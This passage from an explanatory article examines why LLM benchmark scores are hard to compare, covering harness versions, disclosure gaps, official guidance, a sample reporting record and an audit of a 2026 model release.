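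A harness also changes over time. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* in May 2026. In notes for an earlier version, reprinted in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, EleutherAI had warned that some coming changes might not be fully compatible with older versions. In version 0.4.10, it corrected an off-by-one error in a length limit that applied when the harness ran models with the engine vLLM. Such a fix can change a score even though the test keeps its name. Citing the harness version with the score has become a common way to describe a protocol, but it works only if the user kept the default settings or publishes the changes.

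Even the same recipe can produce a different test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the results with Stanford's official records, question by question. They found several kinds of mismatch:

- On a test of matching product listings, the rerun drew different questions from the official run, because the software that prepared the data had put the rows in another order.
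- On a reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers, which scored zero. In the rerun, the models wrote answers and scored slightly above zero.
- On a test of facts from Wikipedia, about 92% of individual scores agreed. Random sampling of the answers could explain the rest.

Pythia's official scores of zero don't measure its reasoning, and a reader who saw only the average would have had no reason to suspect them. The fault was visible in the saved answers, though it wasn't always possible to tell from them what had caused it.

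Finally, developers don't have to use a shared harness, and those who do can still train their models to fit it. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the separators used in particular versions of the harness. This could raise the models' scores without improving their knowledge or reasoning.

### Official and community rules

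Governments began to publish guidance on these choices in 2026. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft of AI 800-2 on January 30. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31 and describes adoption as voluntary. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistical methods and applies them to 22 models.

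Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, followed in July with International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on NIST's draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. Its most useful rule for comparisons separates two parts of the protocol:

- *Scoring* should always be the same for every model, including the criteria and any judge model.
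- *Prompts and settings* should be the same only as far as the purpose requires. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may adapt the prompt to it.

The network also asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the hosting company, the exact code version, and all prompts and settings. It advises them to run a small trial first and compare the result with published scores, because a host may be running the model badly.

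The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to an obligation. The network points out that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid, both within the test and in real conditions. But companies choose whether to sign the code, and the requirement is in its safety and security chapter, so it concerns risk assessments more than the benchmark table in a product announcement. None of these documents requires a company to use a particular prompt or harness when it compares its model with a rival's.

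Researchers have also tried to standardise how test results are recorded. Every Eval Ever, the project behind the HELM reruns, provides a common file format and a public database for results. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates the project's launch to February 2026. Hugging Face launched Community Evals the same month, letting outsiders submit scores to a model's page. By May, the Every Eval Ever database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

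Each record can state who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also include every prompt and answer. When two sources report different results, the database keeps both. For example, it treats LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% as valid and records that they came from different harnesses.

Little of this is required. An early version of the format on Hugging Face required only six top-level entries: the format's version, an identifier, the date of retrieval, the source, the model and the results. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low so the database could accept old results with missing details. That makes sense for an archive, but it means a file can satisfy the format without including the prompt, the temperature or the number of worked examples.

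### What evaluators leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used this database to measure how much evaluators disclose. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and looked for the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were only the temperature and the token limit.

At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations, the token limit from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In those pairs, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the required settings, while developers had filled in none.

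These figures probably overstate how much goes undisclosed, because the programs that fill the database can miss details, such as temperature, that a developer gives in a paper's appendix. But such disclosure helps readers little if they have to search an appendix for every score in a table. A later count in Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covers 134,652 results, 78% of which have at least one undisclosed item. The fall doesn't prove that evaluators have changed their habits, because the newer results may come from better-documented sources.

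Outside checks are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where they could compare scores from different organisations, the scores in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than their 5% threshold. Chance explains some of these differences, because the threshold is the same for a test with 198 questions as for one with 14,000. Even so, a reader shouldn't assume that an outside run would confirm a developer's score.

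Papers also often omit the inference engine, the software that runs the model, although the choice of engine can change a score. Verma cites Pape and colleagues' search of about 35,000 machine-learning papers, which found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Among those without public code, only about 36% named the engine.

Evaluation Cards shows such gaps beside each score, but it doesn't assign grades or enforce anything. It can embarrass a developer who leaves out the settings only if buyers and journalists look at it.

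### A reporting record

An evaluator can avoid most of these gaps by reporting each choice in one line. This record describes two invented runs of one open-weight model on MMLU.

| Choice | Zero-shot run | Five-shot run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the effect of worked examples | Same |
| Model | Model A, instruction-tuned, weights of May 2, 2026 | Same |
| Access | Own computer; engine, version and number precision named | Same |
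| Harness | Evaluation Harness 0.4.12, with the changed task file published | Same |
| Questions | Test split, all 14,042 | Same |
| Worked examples | None | MMLU's standard five per subject, in their published order, answers only |
| Instruction | "Reply with the letter only"; full prompt published | Same |
| System prompt | None | None |
| Layout | Chat template, one user message | Chat template, examples as earlier turns |
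| Reasoning and tools | Off | Off |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, one answer per question | Same |
| Length | Limit 256 tokens; median 2; 0.1% cut off | Limit 256 tokens; median 1; none cut off |
| Answer reading | First letter from A to D standing alone; code published | Same |
| Unreadable answers | 0.6%, counted as wrong | 0.1%, counted as wrong |
| Failed requests | None | None |
| Prompt tuning | Three wordings tried on 200 validation questions | Same three wordings, same questions |
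| Averaging | Over questions | Same |
| Date and tester | June 3, 2026, independent laboratory | June 4, 2026, same laboratory |
| Accuracy | 81.0% (11,374 right) | 80.2% (11,262 right) |
| Difference | 0.8 points; 95% interval 0.3 to 1.3, from paired results | |
| Saved data | Every prompt and reply | Same |

The record shows that the few-shot examples didn't help this model, and that failures to read its answers don't explain the result. The zero-shot run had more unreadable answers, which reduced its lead. Among readable answers alone, it leads by about 1.2 points.

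A line marked "same" is as useful as one that shows a difference. Without the lines on reasoning and length, a reader couldn't rule out that the model had reasoned in one run and answered directly in the other. The length line follows Verma, who recommends reporting the limit, the actual lengths, the share of answers cut off and the conditions that end a reply. Biderman and colleagues ask for the tuning line, including which models and questions the evaluator used to develop the prompt. For a closed model, the evaluator would name the company's service and the dated version in the access line, and write "unknown" for anything the company doesn't disclose.

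*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) comes close to this standard in a test of causal reasoning. All the language models received the same information and instructions, without tools or voting, and one program scored every answer. An appendix lists the models' identifiers, the dates, the sampling settings and the rule for extracting answers. Batzoglou also admits that the saved data has no uniform log of repeated requests. This could matter because a model that gets a second attempt after a failed reply has an advantage over one that doesn't. Because Batzoglou discloses the gap, readers can decide how much weight to give a small difference.

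A release table has no room for 20 lines of detail per score, but a footnote can give the details that most often change a ranking: "MMLU test split, 14,042 questions; zero-shot, no reasoning, one answer; Evaluation Harness 0.4.12; all models run by us in June 2026." The full record can go in an appendix.

### Auditing a 2026 release

Published tables rarely include such a record, so readers have to work out which rows can be compared fairly. Some rows are comparable as printed, others need a rerun, and some comparisons can't be settled with existing models.

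*No Second Run*, the report on a 2026 base model called 801-30B-A3B, has all three kinds. SII and Xinxu AI trained the model from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens. It has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each token. The developers set out three levels of comparison with other companies' models, from the fairest to the one they consider least favourable to their own. They also compare the model with their earlier pilot runs.

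| Comparison | Reported result | What else differs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model against Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 801 ahead | Nothing that matters, if prompts and scoring match | Comparable |
| Base model against Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 801 behind | The rival is larger | Comparable, but not at equal size |
| The base models after identical fine-tuning | Same order | How well the fine-tuning data suits each model | Needs a rerun with other data |
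| 801 after light fine-tuning against rivals' finished models, on four agent tests | 801 has the highest average | All the later training, and possibly the scaffold | Can't show which base model is better |
| 801 against its own two pilot runs, each after 1 trillion tokens | 56.83 against 47.78 and 51.96 | Data and training recipe together | Gain comparable, cause unsettled |

Comparing base models with each other avoids differences in later training. The condition about prompts matters more than usual here, because base models vary so much in whether they can answer multiple-choice questions by letter. While training 801, its developers estimated its highest achievable score by taking the best result over several protocols. That is reasonable for monitoring one model, but in a comparison every model should be scored with the same list of protocols. The rival models are open, and the developers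 have promised to release 801's weights, so outsiders can run all four models under OLMES and check the ranking.

The loss to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a fair result for someone choosing the best base model of roughly this size. It doesn't show that Qwen's training method is better, because Qwen's model is larger and so had an advantage before training began.

*Identical fine-tuning.* Giving every model the same extra training, a version of the remedy Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed, removes some differences in how familiar the models are with the tasks. But 801's developers chose the fine-tuning data. They had also guided its earlier training by measuring how well intermediate versions did after small amounts of fine-tuning. If those measurements used similar data, 801's training recipe may be tailored to it. Repeating the comparison with a dataset someone else selects would show whether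 801 keeps its ranking.

*Light fine-tuning against finished models.* In this row, 801 was fine-tuned on 6 billion tokens, with no reinforcement learning (training by reward). The other models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had completed their makers' full training. 801's developers call the result a reference point and say it isn't a like-for-like comparison.

The original training of 801 had already included 134 billion tokens of agent data, more than 20 times the amount used in fine-tuning. Most of it came from agents working on 220,000 real code changes in nine different scaffolds. "Light" describes only the last stage of training, so the win may be less impressive than the mismatch first suggests. Qwen's models may also have seen agent data early on, so we can't tell from the row how much of the result comes from a better base model and how much from practice on similar tasks.

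An evaluator could still improve this row by rerunning all the models in one scaffold and reporting the four tests separately, since a large win on one test can decide the average. The rerun would show which of the current models is the better agent, but not which would be better if 801 also received complete training, because that version doesn't exist yet.

All three scores are averages over the same 22 benchmarks after training on the same number of tokens, so the comparison showing a 9-point gain over the first pilot is sound. The developers credit a combination of fixes, new data and a revised recipe, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. That would require retraining the model with one change at a time, and a single full run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

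The most reliable claim in the release is therefore that 801 beats two base models of its size and trails a larger one. The claim that 801, after light fine-tuning, beats finished models is the most likely to attract attention but the hardest to interpret.

### The case against strict standardisation

If everyone had to use the same prompt for each test, tables would be easier to read and developers couldn't pick the prompt that gives their model the best score. The main objection is that later models would be tested with prompts that suit earlier ones.

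In an example from their own work, Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in 2022, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze formulation but 26.5%, about chance, with lettered options. Its answers showed it wasn't following the lettered format. They write that if that format had been the standard at the time, they might have concluded that their training data was worthless and wasted a lot of work and computing time looking for the wrong fault. But a year or two later, a standard that used only the cloze formulation would have hidden most of Mistral-7B's lead over Llama 2 7B.

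Many popular benchmarks also predate few-shot prompting or chat models. Biderman and colleagues examined a selection of them and found that evaluators still follow the original method for only two, MMLU and MATH. If evaluators had been required to keep each benchmark's original method, they would have had to fine-tune models on many of these benchmarks.

A fixed prompt is also the wrong way to measure a model's abilities. The International Network says that a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do". This matters most in safety tests, where an awkward prompt could hide a dangerous ability.

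Defenders of standards can answer most of this by versioning the prompt. Evaluators keep version 1 for old comparisons and introduce version 2 when models change. Running a group of available models under both versions shows how much the new prompt changes each model's score, so evaluators don't have to treat the two sets of scores as interchangeable. OLMES offers another answer for base models by running both formats, so neither GPT-NeoX-20B nor Mistral-7B depends on a single format.

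Prompt versions don't help with a model that its maker withdrew before version 2 appeared. Someone also has to decide when a prompt is out of date, and companies whose models do badly with it will always have an argument for replacing it.

Adapting the prompt to each model also has problems. The network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions and keeping the rest for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 60 questions for the final score, and a score near 77% would have a standard error of at least 5 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. On a small test, an evaluator would do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere. Tuning also takes money and skill, which gives large companies an advantage they wouldn't have with a fixed prompt.

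The case for standardisation is therefore strongest for scoring and reporting. Requiring a complete record doesn't make a new model look weak, as an old prompt can, and a good scoring rule can accept new answer formats as long as the evaluator rescores every model. A fixed, numbered default prompt is still the better basis for a general ranking. A developer who thinks the default understates its model's ability can tune a prompt, give rival models the same chance, and publish a second score beside the default one. The developer should include the tuned prompt and report how much effort went into it.
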